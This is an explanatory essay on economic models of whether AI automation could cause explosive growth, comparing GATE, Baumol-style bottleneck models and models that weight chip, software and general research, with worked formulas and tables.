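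### Rapid growth without an intelligence explosion

In *AGI is still 30 years away*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil and Besiroglu say the economy could double every year after artificial general intelligence arrives, which they expect in 2045 or later. They think this even though they do not find an intelligence explosion plausible.

Erdil and Besiroglu gave their reasons in an earlier review, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They weighed three arguments for explosive growth, in the looser sense of more than 30% a year, against nine objections. All three arguments assume that AI can do people's work and that investment can produce more AI.

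The first argument uses a simple equation,

output = *A* × *K*^*b*

where *A* is the level of technology and *K* is the stock of machines, including those that do the work of people. If twice as many machines produce twice as much, *b* is 1. Scarce land or other fixed inputs would make it smaller. Technology also improves as the economy spends more on research, though ideas get harder to find. Using the estimates of Bloom and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that doubling research spending eventually raises *A* by a factor of 2^0.32. Doubling both machines and research therefore multiplies output by 2^(*b* + 0.32). If that is more than 2, growth accelerates. The condition holds whenever *b* is above 0.68. With *b* at 0.8, for instance, doubling the inputs multiplies output by about 2.17.

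This argument gives technology a bigger role than the later essay might suggest. If technology (*A*) stayed fixed, growth would be exponential at best. Technological progress may therefore account for a minority of growth and still be the reason growth speeds up. Erdil and Barnett can reply that much of this progress comes from practice and better management rather than research, but their position then depends on practice and management continuing to produce progress when machines do most jobs. The US data they cite cannot show whether that would happen.

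For the second argument, Erdil and Besiroglu hold technology constant and ask how fast a digital workforce could grow. They assume that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second and that AI software is as efficient as the brain. At the hardware prices they used, the computing power for one digital worker would cost about $15,000. In their model, output grows by more than 30% a year if that cost is below $150,000 × *s*^(10/7), where *s* is the share of output saved and invested. At $15,000 per worker, *s* has to be at least 20%, which is in line with past rates in Western countries and well below those in East Asia.

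The result depends heavily on the cost of an AI worker, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten. To grow by 30% a year, the economy would have to invest its entire output if an AI worker cost $150,000, but only 4% of it at $1,500. Erdil and Besiroglu also assume that machines lose much less than 30% of their value a year, while Epoch AI later used about 30% for AI hardware. Using Epoch AI's rate in their formula doubles the effective cost of a workforce growing at 30% a year and raises the required savings rate from 20% to about 32%. Neither adjustment rules out the conclusion, but both show how much it depends on assumptions about hardware.

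The third argument is that output would make a one-time jump to a much higher level if AI took over a large share of tasks within a few years. Growth would be very fast during the transition, even if it slowed again afterwards.

Among the nine objections, Erdil and Besiroglu took regulation seriously, because governments could restrict how companies develop or use AI. They thought such restrictions would require lasting cooperation between countries, which would be hard to maintain when the potential gains are so large and AI keeps getting cheaper to train. They found many of the other objections too vague about numbers. The objection that land or energy will eventually limit growth, for example, doesn't specify whether the limit is twice today's output or a thousand times. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but warned against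 confidence in that estimate because it applies growth models to conditions far outside the data economists have tested them on.

### A model of the whole economy

*GATE* (2025) develops these arguments into a simulation of the world economy. Epoch AI built the model, whose name stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, and offers an interactive version with assumptions users can change. The model has three connected modules.

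- **AI development.** Investment buys chips, research on hardware and research on software, which together determine the supply of effective compute. Better software immediately improves every existing chip, but better hardware improves only new ones. Expanding quickly is expensive, because the cost rises more than quadratically with the rate of investment.
- **Automation.** Larger training runs allow AI to do a larger share of tasks. If the range from the first effects to full automation covers five orders of magnitude of compute, for example, each tenfold increase automates another fifth of the remaining work. The compute left over from training runs "digital workers", whose number in each task is the compute available for the task divided by what one worker needs.
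- **Production.** People and digital workers do the tasks, and their combined work produces output together with ordinary capital and a fixed input such as land. Part of the output goes back into AI, which closes the loop.

In the model, a single imaginary planner divides output between consumption, chips, the two kinds of research and other capital to make people's consumption over all future time as valuable as possible. Nobody competes or bargains over prices. In the basic version the planner also knows exactly how much compute full automation will require. Such a planner will give up a lot of consumption today to bring automation forward.

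The tasks depend on one another, so those that only people can do become bottlenecks. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6 by default. (Labour's elasticity of output is also about 0.6 but measures something else.) With this elasticity of substitution, GATE's formula gives the largest increase in the economy's total labour input that unlimited digital workers could produce at each stage of automation, compared with an economy where people do everything.

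| Share of tasks automated | Maximum labour input if displaced workers move to other tasks | Maximum if they leave work altogether |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 5.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 70% | 21 times | 6.4 times |
| 90% | about 350 times | about 35 times |
| 100% | no ceiling | no ceiling |

Each ceiling is finite, so very fast growth before full automation requires the automated share to keep rising quickly. Raising that share from 30% to 50% multiplies the first ceiling by about 2.3. With a labour elasticity of 0.6 and the same amount of other capital, output could rise by about two thirds. That is growth of 19% a year if the rise takes three years, or 2.6% a year if it takes twenty. GATE's results before full automation therefore depend at least as much on how fast companies automate as on how strong the bottlenecks are.

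### What GATE predicts, and how far to trust it

Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that simulated economic growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and passes 30% a year when AI can do somewhere between 50% and 70%. They had expected bottlenecks to slow growth more. They then added three assumptions that slow growth: investors capture only part of the benefits of research, investors are unsure how much AI will ever automate, and workers who lose their tasks do not find others. Even then, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak in the twentieth century.

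The investment figures are much harder to believe. In the default simulation, the world spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about 24% of its output. Potlogea and Ho explain that AI could eventually take over work for which people now earn about $50 trillion a year, so reaching that point even slightly sooner is worth an enormous amount to the planner. Actual commitments were far smaller. OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest, was $500 billion. If investors are uncertain and cannot capture all the benefits, the simulated share falls to about 15% of world output, which is still far above actual spending.

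Potlogea and Ho think this may mean the world is investing too little, but they admit that they cannot fully explain the gap and that investors may see something the model leaves out. That possibility deserves at least as much weight as underinvestment. In the default simulation, the world economy also grows by 23% in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely. Overall, they conclude only that it is unreasonable to be nearly certain that explosive growth will happen or that it won't.

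Some of *GATE*'s simplifications make growth too fast. The model has no limit on training data, no competition between companies and no delay while workers retrain. It also assumes software alone can do every job, although many jobs would need robots. Other simplifications make growth too slow, above all the absence of technological progress outside AI. Epoch AI's post introducing the model, *GATE* (2025), therefore recommends treating the results as a qualitative picture rather than a forecast. Epoch AI's impact report for 2025 still listed fitting the model to real-world data as future work.

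Two of these choices matter more for the dispute about chips than for the growth rate. GATE cannot test Erdil and Barnett's claim that ordinary work adds more than research, because the only research it includes is on AI hardware and software. It is also not a fair test of a software-led intelligence explosion. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that software in the model can improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grows by more than 1,000%. So the model's broad growth is partly a result of how Epoch AI set it up.

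GATE also has only one kind of output, which the planner can turn into consumer goods, chips or anything else. It has no separate industries for housing, medicine or bookkeeping, so it cannot show how evenly growth would spread among them. It does separate investment in computing from other investment. According to the introduction to the model, spending on computing rises about fiftyfold, to more than 10% of world output, before AI produces much of value. The money goes into fabs and data centres, and part of it comes out of conventional capital. GATE is the model closest to the broad view, yet the first large change in it is a boom in chips. Growth in the rest of the economy follows as AI takes over more of the tasks there.

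## The case that bottlenecks would hold back both

Growth in GATE is fast because AI takes over one group of tasks soon after another. Economists who expect slower growth think the last tasks will take much longer to automate, and will limit the gains from all the others until AI can do them. This would apply to chips as well as the wider economy. A chip company with a million AI designers still has to wait for test wafers, and an insurer with a million AI clerks still needs builders to repair the houses it insures. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI researchers largely to this assumption.

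### Baumol's cost disease

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). Their model divides production into many tasks, which automation shifts from people to machines. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so bottlenecks can limit growth even when AI does most of the work. Growth can still become explosive if AI does every task in both production and research.

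They connected this with Baumol's cost disease, which the economist William Baumol described in 1967. A string quartet needs as many musicians and as much time to play a piece as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker makes far more per hour. Musicians' pay still has to rise roughly in line with factory pay, or they would take other jobs, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people still want both, a growing share of their spending goes to concerts and other things whose productivity has hardly changed.

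The opposite happens to the sector that improves. Suppose AI does a share *f* of all tasks and people do the rest. The output of AI's tasks rises from 1 to *x*, while the output of the others stays at 1. The formula for two inputs then becomes

output = [*f* *x*^ρ + (1 − *f*)]^(1/ρ)

and the automated tasks' share of spending is *f* *x*^ρ divided by everything inside the square brackets. If AI does half the tasks and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, ρ is −1, and the formula gives these results:

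| Output of the automated tasks (*x*) | Total output | Automated tasks' share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% |
| Unlimited | 2 | 0% |

In the third row, the automated half of the economy produces a hundred times as much as before, but its prices have fallen by a much larger factor, so customers spend less on it in total.

Something like this has happened to computers. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report that a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. The share of US private business income that goes to the owners of computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, but has since fallen to 3.0%. They take the decline as evidence that the elasticity is below 1.

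The same could happen to AI chips, which might improve faster than anything else in the economy and still make up a shrinking share of it. But for most of this period computers could do only a limited range of work. In Hanson's model, computers' share of income rises sharply because they take over labour's role in production. The share falls as chips improve and rises as they take on new tasks, so its direction depends on which happens faster.

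### The ceiling

The last row of the table shows the ceiling on output. Since ρ is negative, *x*^ρ shrinks towards zero as *x* grows, so the first term in the brackets disappears and output approaches (1 − *f*)^(1/ρ). With an elasticity of 0.5, this limit is 1/(1 − *f*). Making the automated tasks infinitely productive therefore doubles output if AI does half of the tasks, and multiplies it by ten if AI does 90% of them.

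For any elasticity σ below 1, the ceiling is 1/(1 − *f*) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ). That power is 1 when σ is 0.5, 3 when σ is 0.75, and 9 when σ is 0.9.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Ceiling with 50% of tasks automated | With 90% | With 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 times | 2.7 times | 7.2 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 8 times | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
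| 0.9 | 512 times | 1 billion times | 10^18 times |
| 1 | no ceiling | no ceiling | no ceiling |

The ceiling is a serious constraint if the elasticity is 0.3 or 0.5. At 0.9, the ceiling is so high that growth would reach other limits first. Whether bottlenecks limit growth much therefore depends on how far below 1 the elasticity is.

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, while GATE uses about 0.6. Jones and Tonetti have no direct estimate for tasks, so they rely on studies of capital and labour as a whole. One review of those studies puts the average at 0.3, and newer studies find values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that these figures are upper bounds, because firms can also respond to a change in wages by automating a task, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are. The argument is reasonable, but the value is still very uncertain. It could be lower,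 or it could be higher if the economy-wide estimates are off.

The formula also gives quick estimates from *f*, the share of spending that currently goes to the automated tasks. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5. Infinitely productive computers that did only what computers do today would add about 3%. Jones and Tonetti also consider AI that does all cognitive work, which they put at half of labour income, or a third of GDP. With infinite productivity in those tasks, GDP would rise by 18% at an elasticity of 0.3, by 50% at 0.5, and to 3.4 times its present level at 0.75.

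But the 18% assumes that nothing else changes, including the number of people in the remaining jobs. If half the labour force were displaced, and all of them moved into the remaining jobs and did them equally well, the labour available there would double and the same formula would give a gain of about 48%. (This is an illustration, not a figure from the paper.) Office workers could not all become electricians and nurses quickly, so the gain in the first few years would probably be closer to 18%. In general, when displaced workers can move, the power in the ceiling formula rises from σ/(1 − σ) to 1/(1 − σ). At an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling with 90% of tasks automated is then 100 times today's output instead of 10.

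### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti also try to measure how much past automation contributed to growth. They use official data for the US private business sector from 1950 to 2023 and for agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and data from 1987 to 2017 for computers, motor vehicles, retail and software. The data cover output, capital, labour and the income each earns, but not how many tasks machines have taken over. To estimate that, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each sector and judge, decade by decade, which of them machines did. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks people still did.

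From these data they split TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (growth in machines' productivity − growth in people's productivity)

Productivity here means how much a machine or a person gets done at a given task. For private business, baseline growth is −0.1% a year, capital's average share is 0.35, and the gap between machines and people is 3.6 percentage points a year. Multiplying the gap by capital's share and adding the baseline gives the 1.2% annual growth in the data. The gap is at least 3 points in every sector, and 9.5 points in computers.

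A firm that automates a task as soon as machines cost no more than people gains nothing at first. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving at the task and a person would not have. Better machines made the US richer mainly because firms kept finding new uses for them. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines improved just as quickly at the tasks they already did, the US would have lost 87% of its total factor productivity growth up to 2023.

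The finding that machines improved at least 3 points a year faster than people is tentative because it depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that firms tend to automate tasks with above-average labour costs, which Jones and Tonetti defend by pointing out that machines are often good at what people find hard. The other is that ChatGPT's estimates of the rate of automation are accurate. If the true rate was half of what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of the gap falls from 3.6 points to 0.1 in private business and becomes negative in software. In the January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimates the "key 'weak link'" in their results.

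### A slow explosion

Jones and Tonetti then model an economy in which AI helps with research as well as production. Automation leads to new ideas, which make more automation worthwhile. In the March draft, if AI continues the historical pattern, this feedback raises output by 13% by 2060 compared with a path of constant growth, and annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. The corresponding 2060 gain in Charles Jones's slides for a May talk is 15%. The January draft's figures, gains of 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060, have circulated widely but are out of date.

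The March draft also includes a much faster scenario, in which machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. In the May slides, growth in this scenario reaches 13% by 2040. The claim that bottlenecks slow growth is therefore compatible with anything from a barely noticeable change to the fastest growth any large economy has ever had.

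Whether growth explodes depends on a number that measures how strongly automation and ideas reinforce each other. Growth explodes if the number is above 1. It is 2.06 in the fast scenario and 0.95 in the historical one, where growth rises very slowly towards an eventual 19% a year. By the paper's approximate formula, the historical scenario would cross the threshold if the automation rate were 1.75% a year instead of 1.7%. ChatGPT's list of tasks cannot be that precise, so the historical data do not show which side of the threshold the economy is on. Which side it is on would make little difference for the next few decades, because growth just above the threshold also accelerates slowly.

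Long-run growth in the model depends on whether machines can eventually do the last few per cent of tasks. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve. If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes. In the historical scenario, both cases look the same for the next 75 years, so early growth figures could not be used to tell which one is coming.

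Charles Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will speed up only after the vast majority of bottlenecks are gone. He still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

### Bottlenecks in research

AI could speed up research on chips or software even if the wider economy grew slowly. Whether it does depends on bottlenecks within research, which Benjamin Jones models separately in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). In his model, a laboratory with a fixed budget divides its money between tasks that people do and tasks that machines do, where "machines" includes microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. How much AI speeds up progress depends on how many of the tasks it can do, how good it is at them, and how easily one task can make up for another.

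In his main example, the elasticity between research tasks is 0.5. If AI becomes infinitely good at some of them, the rate of progress initially rises to

1 ÷ (share of the budget spent on the other tasks)²

times its earlier level. The share is squared because the laboratory can move money from tasks that AI has made almost free to the ones that still hold it back.

Machines and other non-labour inputs make up about a third of research spending. If all of them became infinitely productive, people's tasks would still account for the other two thirds, and progress would be 2.25 times as fast. But AI cannot replace a telescope or a building. If it could do only half of the non-labour tasks, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

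Having machines take over more of people's tasks makes a much bigger difference than improving them at the tasks they already do. If infinitely capable machines did all their present tasks and a quarter of what human researchers do, research could speed up by at most 4 times. If they took over 90% of the human tasks, the limit would be 225 times. A tenfold speed-up is impossible until machines take over slightly more than half of the human tasks. At 60%, it requires machines about 100 times as productive as today's, and at 80%, only 10 times.

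Benjamin Jones gives several reasons for choosing an elasticity of 0.5. In 2019, he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a median of about 0.5. That study looked at how the contributions of different people combine, so it is indirect evidence about how people and machines combine. He also points out that a computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics has not sped up nearly that much. Progress in economics is hard to measure, though, and faster calculation was never meant to replace most of an economist's work.

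The model implies that AI would speed up some fields more than others. Very capable AI could enormously speed up pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is cognitive. Drug development and particle physics depend on experiments, which limits how much AI could speed them up. Chip technology is somewhere between these groups, because much of circuit design happens on a computer but a new manufacturing process has to work on real wafers.

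New technology then meets a second set of bottlenecks when it reaches the economy, a problem Benjamin Jones calls the "double bottleneck". The slowest industries have the most influence on overall growth, even if AI greatly speeds up research in a few others, so a general boom is harder to achieve than rapid progress in one field. Speeding up chip research tenfold would require AI to do most of that research, whereas speeding up economic growth tenfold would require similar advances in most of the industries people depend on.

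He does not conclude that AI would be unimportant. If it raised annual productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6%, living standards in 150 years would be about 50 times today's.

### Thinking and doing

The economist Jakub Growiec divides production differently. In *Accelerating Economic Growth* (2022), he treats all production as physical action guided by instructions. He calls the sources of action (muscles, machines and robots) hardware, and the sources of instructions (human thought and computer code) software. Machines can replace people in either role, but instructions are a poor substitute for action, so a bakery cannot keep baking more bread just by improving its recipe.

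In the models with many tasks, AI removes a bottleneck whenever it takes over another task. In Growiec's framework, the main bottleneck would remain even if AI took over all the thinking, because every product also needs physical action. A software-led intelligence explosion would enormously increase the supply of instructions without adding any action, so output would soon approach a ceiling. Running AI on more chips would also add little to output unless the economy gained more machines for the AI to direct.

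This objection is weaker against the full-stack explosion, in which robots would do physical work. Growth would then depend on how quickly the economy could build and power machines, and any essential physical work that robots could not do would remain a bottleneck.

### How fast the remaining tasks would have to go

These ceilings all apply to a fixed amount of automation. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues reply that the ceiling keeps rising if the share of tasks left to people falls fast enough. Their main model of AI research leaves out such bottlenecks.

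The formulas above show how fast that has to be. Let *h* be the share of tasks left to people, 1 − *f*, and let *a* be the percentage rate at which *h* shrinks. If displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, the ceiling rises at the rate *a*/(1 − σ). An economy that wants to keep growing at a rate *g* therefore needs

*a* ≥ (1 − σ) × *g*

leaving aside any improvement in what people can do at their own tasks. If displaced workers leave work altogether, the right-hand side has to be divided by σ, which makes the condition harder to meet.

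When *a* is constant, the ceiling rises at a constant rate, and growth can be fast but steady. Strictly explosive growth requires *a* to keep increasing so that *h* reaches zero in finite time. If some fixed share of essential tasks always needs people, however small, the ceiling eventually stops rising.

For the looser definition of explosive growth, 30% a year, the share of tasks left to people would have to fall each year by the following amounts:

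| Elasticity of substitution | If displaced workers move to other tasks | If they leave work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 23% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 8% |

By ChatGPT's count, the rate of automation in US private business has averaged about 1.7% a year since 1950 and has slowed slightly since 2000. Even in computers, it was only 4.2%. With an elasticity of 0.3 and workers who can move, automation would have to proceed at ten times its past rate. People did about 19% of tasks in 2023, and ten years at the required rate would reduce that share to 3%.

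Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Charles Jones, predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots to do ordinary physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and attributes nearly all of the disagreement with Jones to differing views on when this will happen. The post cites the steady increase in the length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. It also points out that the data Jones and Tonetti use end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

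A trend that ends in 2023 is indeed poor evidence against a break that may have started since. But METR's results come mainly from software tasks, so they are better evidence about office work than about physical work, and the post simply asserts that the pattern will extend to robots. Self-driving cars are a reason for caution, because more than 20 years have passed since they completed a desert race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in 2005. An AI that can do a task also can't necessarily take over a job. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Charles Jones points out that there are now more radiologists, with higher pay, because they do more than read scans.

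Bayesian Investor also argues that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the bottleneck. This is true of the elasticity between human tasks and machine tasks, but the economy could then run short of something else, such as energy, which Bayesian Investor expects to limit growth after 2030. If energy were the bottleneck, the same formula would apply, with the growth of the energy supply in place of the speed of automation.

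Chips could also meet the condition on speed long before the whole economy does. Chip companies have relatively few kinds of work to automate and a lot of money to spend on it, whereas the wider economy includes nursing homes, kindergartens and building sites. If robots could run almost every step in a fab while people still did a tenth of the work elsewhere, computing power could grow very quickly and the economy much more slowly. Chips would then become very cheap, and their share of spending would fall unless chips also took over new tasks.

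## Which sector's automation adds most to acceleration

AI will probably automate chip research, software research and ordinary work at different rates, so it matters how much each contributes to the feedback loops. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues weight each sector in a model published through the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) in 2026, and chip research has by far the largest weight. In their model, automating another 1% of chip research moves the economy as close to explosive growth as automating another 5% of the work of producing goods and services.

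This supports the case that chips are the main channel less strongly than it appears to, because the weight covers only research that makes chips better, and the model has no separate industry for manufacturing them. The weight also depends on one historical estimate, which Basil Halperin, one of the model's authors, agrees is probably too high.

### One trip around the loops

The model has four sectors. Software research raises algorithmic efficiency, hardware research improves the quality of chips, and general research raises technology in the rest of the economy. The output sector makes everything that people consume or invest in, from bread to chips. All four can use AI labour, which is the product of three quantities:

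AI labour = software efficiency × chip quality × number of chips

AI does a fixed share of the tasks in each sector, and people do the rest. The shares are *fS* in software research, *fH* in hardware research, *fA* in general research and *fY* in output. A constant fraction of output goes to new chips, and another constant fraction to ordinary machines and buildings.

Tracing how a doubling of AI labour feeds back into AI labour shows when growth explodes. If AI does half the tasks in software research, the doubling raises research input there by half a doubling, or about 41%. Software efficiency then eventually rises by *r*/2 doublings, where *r* is the returns to software research. Chip quality responds in the same way to AI labour in hardware research. AI labour also raises output, by doing some of the work and by improving general technology, and the extra output buys more chips.

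The doublings in software efficiency, chip quality and the number of chips add up, and growth is explosive if they come to more than the one doubling that started the process. With the estimates that Davidson and colleagues use, this happens when

1 × *fS* + 5 × *fH* + 0.53 × *fA* + 1 × *fY* > 1

Take an economy in which AI has made much more progress in software research than anywhere else:

| Sector | AI's share of tasks | Weight | Contribution |
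|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | 50% | 1 | 0.50 |
| Hardware research | 5% | 5 | 0.25 |
| General research | 5% | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Output | 10% | 1 | 0.10 |
| Total | | | 0.88 |

Here a doubling of AI labour leads to another 0.88 of a doubling, which leads to another 0.77, and so on. The series adds up to about eight doublings, so AI labour ends up more than 250 times as large as it would otherwise have been, but it does not explode. To reach the threshold for an explosion, AI would have to take over about 2.5 more percentage points of hardware research, 12 more of software research or output, or 23 more of general research.

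The response becomes much stronger as the total approaches 1. One doubling of AI labour eventually leads to two if the total is 0.5, to four if it is 0.75 and to 20 if it is 0.95, so a modest amount of extra automation can make a large difference in the model. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a general-audience column about the paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, reports that the economy's long-run growth would double if AI did 8% of the tasks in every sector and would become explosive at 13%.

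### Where the weights come from

The weights for software and hardware research are the values of *r* in those fields. When research grows steadily for a long time, economists can estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of the research input. The figure for chips comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom and colleagues.

Halperin explained the calculation in *Basil Halperin*, an episode of a podcast hosted by fellow economists Benzell and Fradkin. Chips have improved by about 40% a year since the 1960s, the doubling every two years known as Moore's Law. Over the same period, the number of people working to improve them has grown by about 8% a year. Dividing 40 by 8 gives an *r* of 5.

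Research has raised productivity much less in the economy as a whole. Halperin puts the growth in the number of researchers at about 4% a year over the last century, while TFP has grown about 1.5% a year. These round figures give an *r* of just under 0.4, and the model uses 0.32.

Better technology leads to more investment in capital, which raises output further. With labour's share of income at 60%, this multiplies technology's long-run effect on output by about 1.67, so general research gets a weight of 0.32 × 1.67, or 0.53. The same adjustment explains the weight of 1 for output. Doubling the AI labour that does a share *fY* of the work raises output by about 0.6 × *fY* of a doubling at first, and the additional investment brings this up to *fY*.

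The weight for software is less certain because nobody has a record of progress in AI software comparable to Moore's Law. In *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (2025), a set of slides on an earlier version of the model, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues give an *r* of 0.825 for Stockfish, a chess program, and about 1.3 for other software. The weight of 1 lies between these values. In the May 2026 draft of the paper, they acknowledge that their estimates of returns come from chess engines and computer vision, and they mention later estimates of 1.2 to 1.8.

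Using those later estimates would matter most if AI automated software research alone. AI would then have to do between 56% and 83% of that research for software to take off, instead of all of it. The economy in the table would be just below the threshold with an *r* of 1.2, at 0.98, and well above it with an *r* of 1.8, at 1.28. But if AI did the same share of tasks everywhere, the required share would fall only from 13% to about 12%, because hardware research contributes much more to the total than software research does.

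Without AI, today's economy would be far from the threshold. Machines already contribute to research, and higher output funds more machines, so a weak version of the loop exists. With the values in the slides, a doubling of capital leads to only about 0.05 of a further doubling through this loop, so automation has to make up nearly all of the difference.

### Thresholds and dates

Davidson and colleagues work out how much AI would have to do if it worked only in certain sectors:

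| Sectors where AI does tasks | Share of tasks needed in each |
|---|---|
| Hardware research | 20% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% |
| All four | 13% |
| Software research | about 100% |

Under the same condition, automating general research alone could never reach the threshold, since even complete automation would contribute only 0.53. Completely automating output alone would contribute exactly 1, and even slow progress by human researchers would then make growth speed up. Trammell and Korinek likewise find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not be enough.

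There is some support here for Erdil and Barnett's view that ordinary work matters more than research. One per cent of the work in the output sector counts almost twice as much as 1% of general research. Their argument does not extend to chip research, which counts five times as much as output. (In their column, Davidson and colleagues say about ten times, but that is close to the ratio between hardware research and general research.)

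One per cent of output is also far more work than 1% of chip research, so the advantage of chip research per job automated must be much greater than five to one. The condition does not measure how hard each job would be to automate. If chip research depends heavily on tacit knowledge and physical experiments, AI might automate several per cent of office work before it could automate 1% of chip research.

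The weights alone are not enough to predict when an explosion would happen, so Davidson and colleagues also ran simulations calibrated to trends in AI progress. In these simulations, a "singularity" is the date when output in the model becomes infinite.

| AI's share of software research | Its share in the other three sectors | Total | Time to singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 1.33 | about 6 years |
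| 80% | 5% | 1.13 | about 16 years |

A change of only 20 percentage points in one sector accounts for the ten-year difference. Davidson and colleagues note in their column that the wait could be many decades for an economy closer to the threshold. An economy can therefore meet the condition for explosive growth and still grow at an ordinary rate for the rest of its inhabitants' lives.

In the faster scenario, software research contributes 1.00 of the total of 1.33, and research on chip quality contributes 0.25. Output and general research contribute the remaining 0.08 by paying for more chips. This is close to what Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill call an AI-technology explosion. The model has no physical limits, so the simulations cannot show whether software or chips would reach their limits first.

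### How much would reach output

In Davidson and colleagues' model, if AI does all the software research and nothing else, output grows exactly as fast as before. AI labour may grow enormously, but no other sector uses it. Their slides begin with a contrasting claim from the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who claimed in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that automating AI research would be enough to set everything else in motion.

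The equations imply the same for hardware research. If AI did more than 20% of it but none of the work in output or general research, chips would improve explosively but output would not grow faster. The 20% and 17% thresholds are therefore for an explosion in AI technology. For the rest of the economy to grow faster, AI must also automate at least a little of the work in output or general research.

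This does not refute Aschenbrenner. He expects automated researchers to solve the obstacles to automating other work, so the shares in the other sectors would rise. In the model, those shares stay wherever the user sets them. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on automation responding to progress in AI, which Davidson and colleagues list among the subjects their model leaves out.

Even with 5% automation elsewhere, output would respond late. Each doubling of AI labour would eventually raise output by about 5.5% (0.077 of a doubling), so AI labour would have to double 13 times, to more than 8,000 times its original amount, to double output. (This follows from the weights; the paper does not report it.) For much of the six years in the faster scenario, the acceleration would be obvious in AI systems and chips but hard to see in the national accounts. That would fit a concern in *The software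 intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay on the evidence about software feedback, that AI progress could speed up before most of the world knew about it.

The sector that brings an explosion closest is also not always the one that raises economic growth the most beforehand. Below the threshold, the model's equations imply that the extra growth in output is proportional to

(0.53 × *fA* + *fY*) ÷ (1 − total)

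where the total is the left-hand side of the condition for explosive growth. The top line measures how much of the economy uses AI labour, and the bottom line captures how strongly the loops amplify it. Output appears in both, while hardware research appears only in the bottom line.

If AI does 1% of the tasks in every sector, automating one more percentage point of tasks in output doubles AI's share there and increases the extra growth by about two thirds. One more point in hardware research increases it by only 6%. In the economy from the earlier table, where the total is already 0.88, one more point in output increases the extra growth by 17%, and one more point in hardware research increases it by 68%.

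If AI advances at the same pace in every sector, automating hardware research starts to add more to economic growth than automating ordinary work when the automated share reaches about 7%, a little more than halfway to the threshold. These calculations are not in the paper either, and they compare long-run growth rates, which the economy would take years to reach. Advocates of broad deployment may therefore be right about the early stages of automation, even if chip research matters most later.

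### The missing chip industry

This analysis doesn't separate chip factories from the rest of the economy. The weight of 5 covers chip technology, while the number of chips depends only on how much the economy produces, because buyers spend a constant fraction of output on them. A bakery and a fab both belong to the output sector, and automating 1% of that sector's work has the same effect wherever the work is.

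The model assumes that chip numbers rise with economic output, because a larger economy buys more chips. It therefore cannot show whether automating chip production or general economic growth adds more to acceleration. For example, it cannot represent a scenario in which robots transform semiconductor manufacturing but leave most other work unchanged.

A rough extension shows what might change if chipmaking were treated as a separate industry. Suppose fabs have their own share of automated tasks and, as elsewhere, wages make up 60% of their costs. The other 40% goes on buildings and machines from the rest of the economy. When AI labour doubles, chip output rises because AI does part of the work in the fabs and because the rest of the economy can supply them with more equipment. The single weight of 1 for output then splits into 0.6 for work in the fabs and 0.4 for work everywhere else.

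Real fabs use a lot of expensive machinery. If wages made up 30% of their costs instead, the weights would be 0.3 for the fabs and 0.7 for the rest of the economy. Less of the total gain would then come from automating the fabs and more from automating their suppliers, though the fabs would probably still offer the larger gain per job automated because they employ so few people. The answer depends on how much chip production relies on other industries, and the model includes no data on that.

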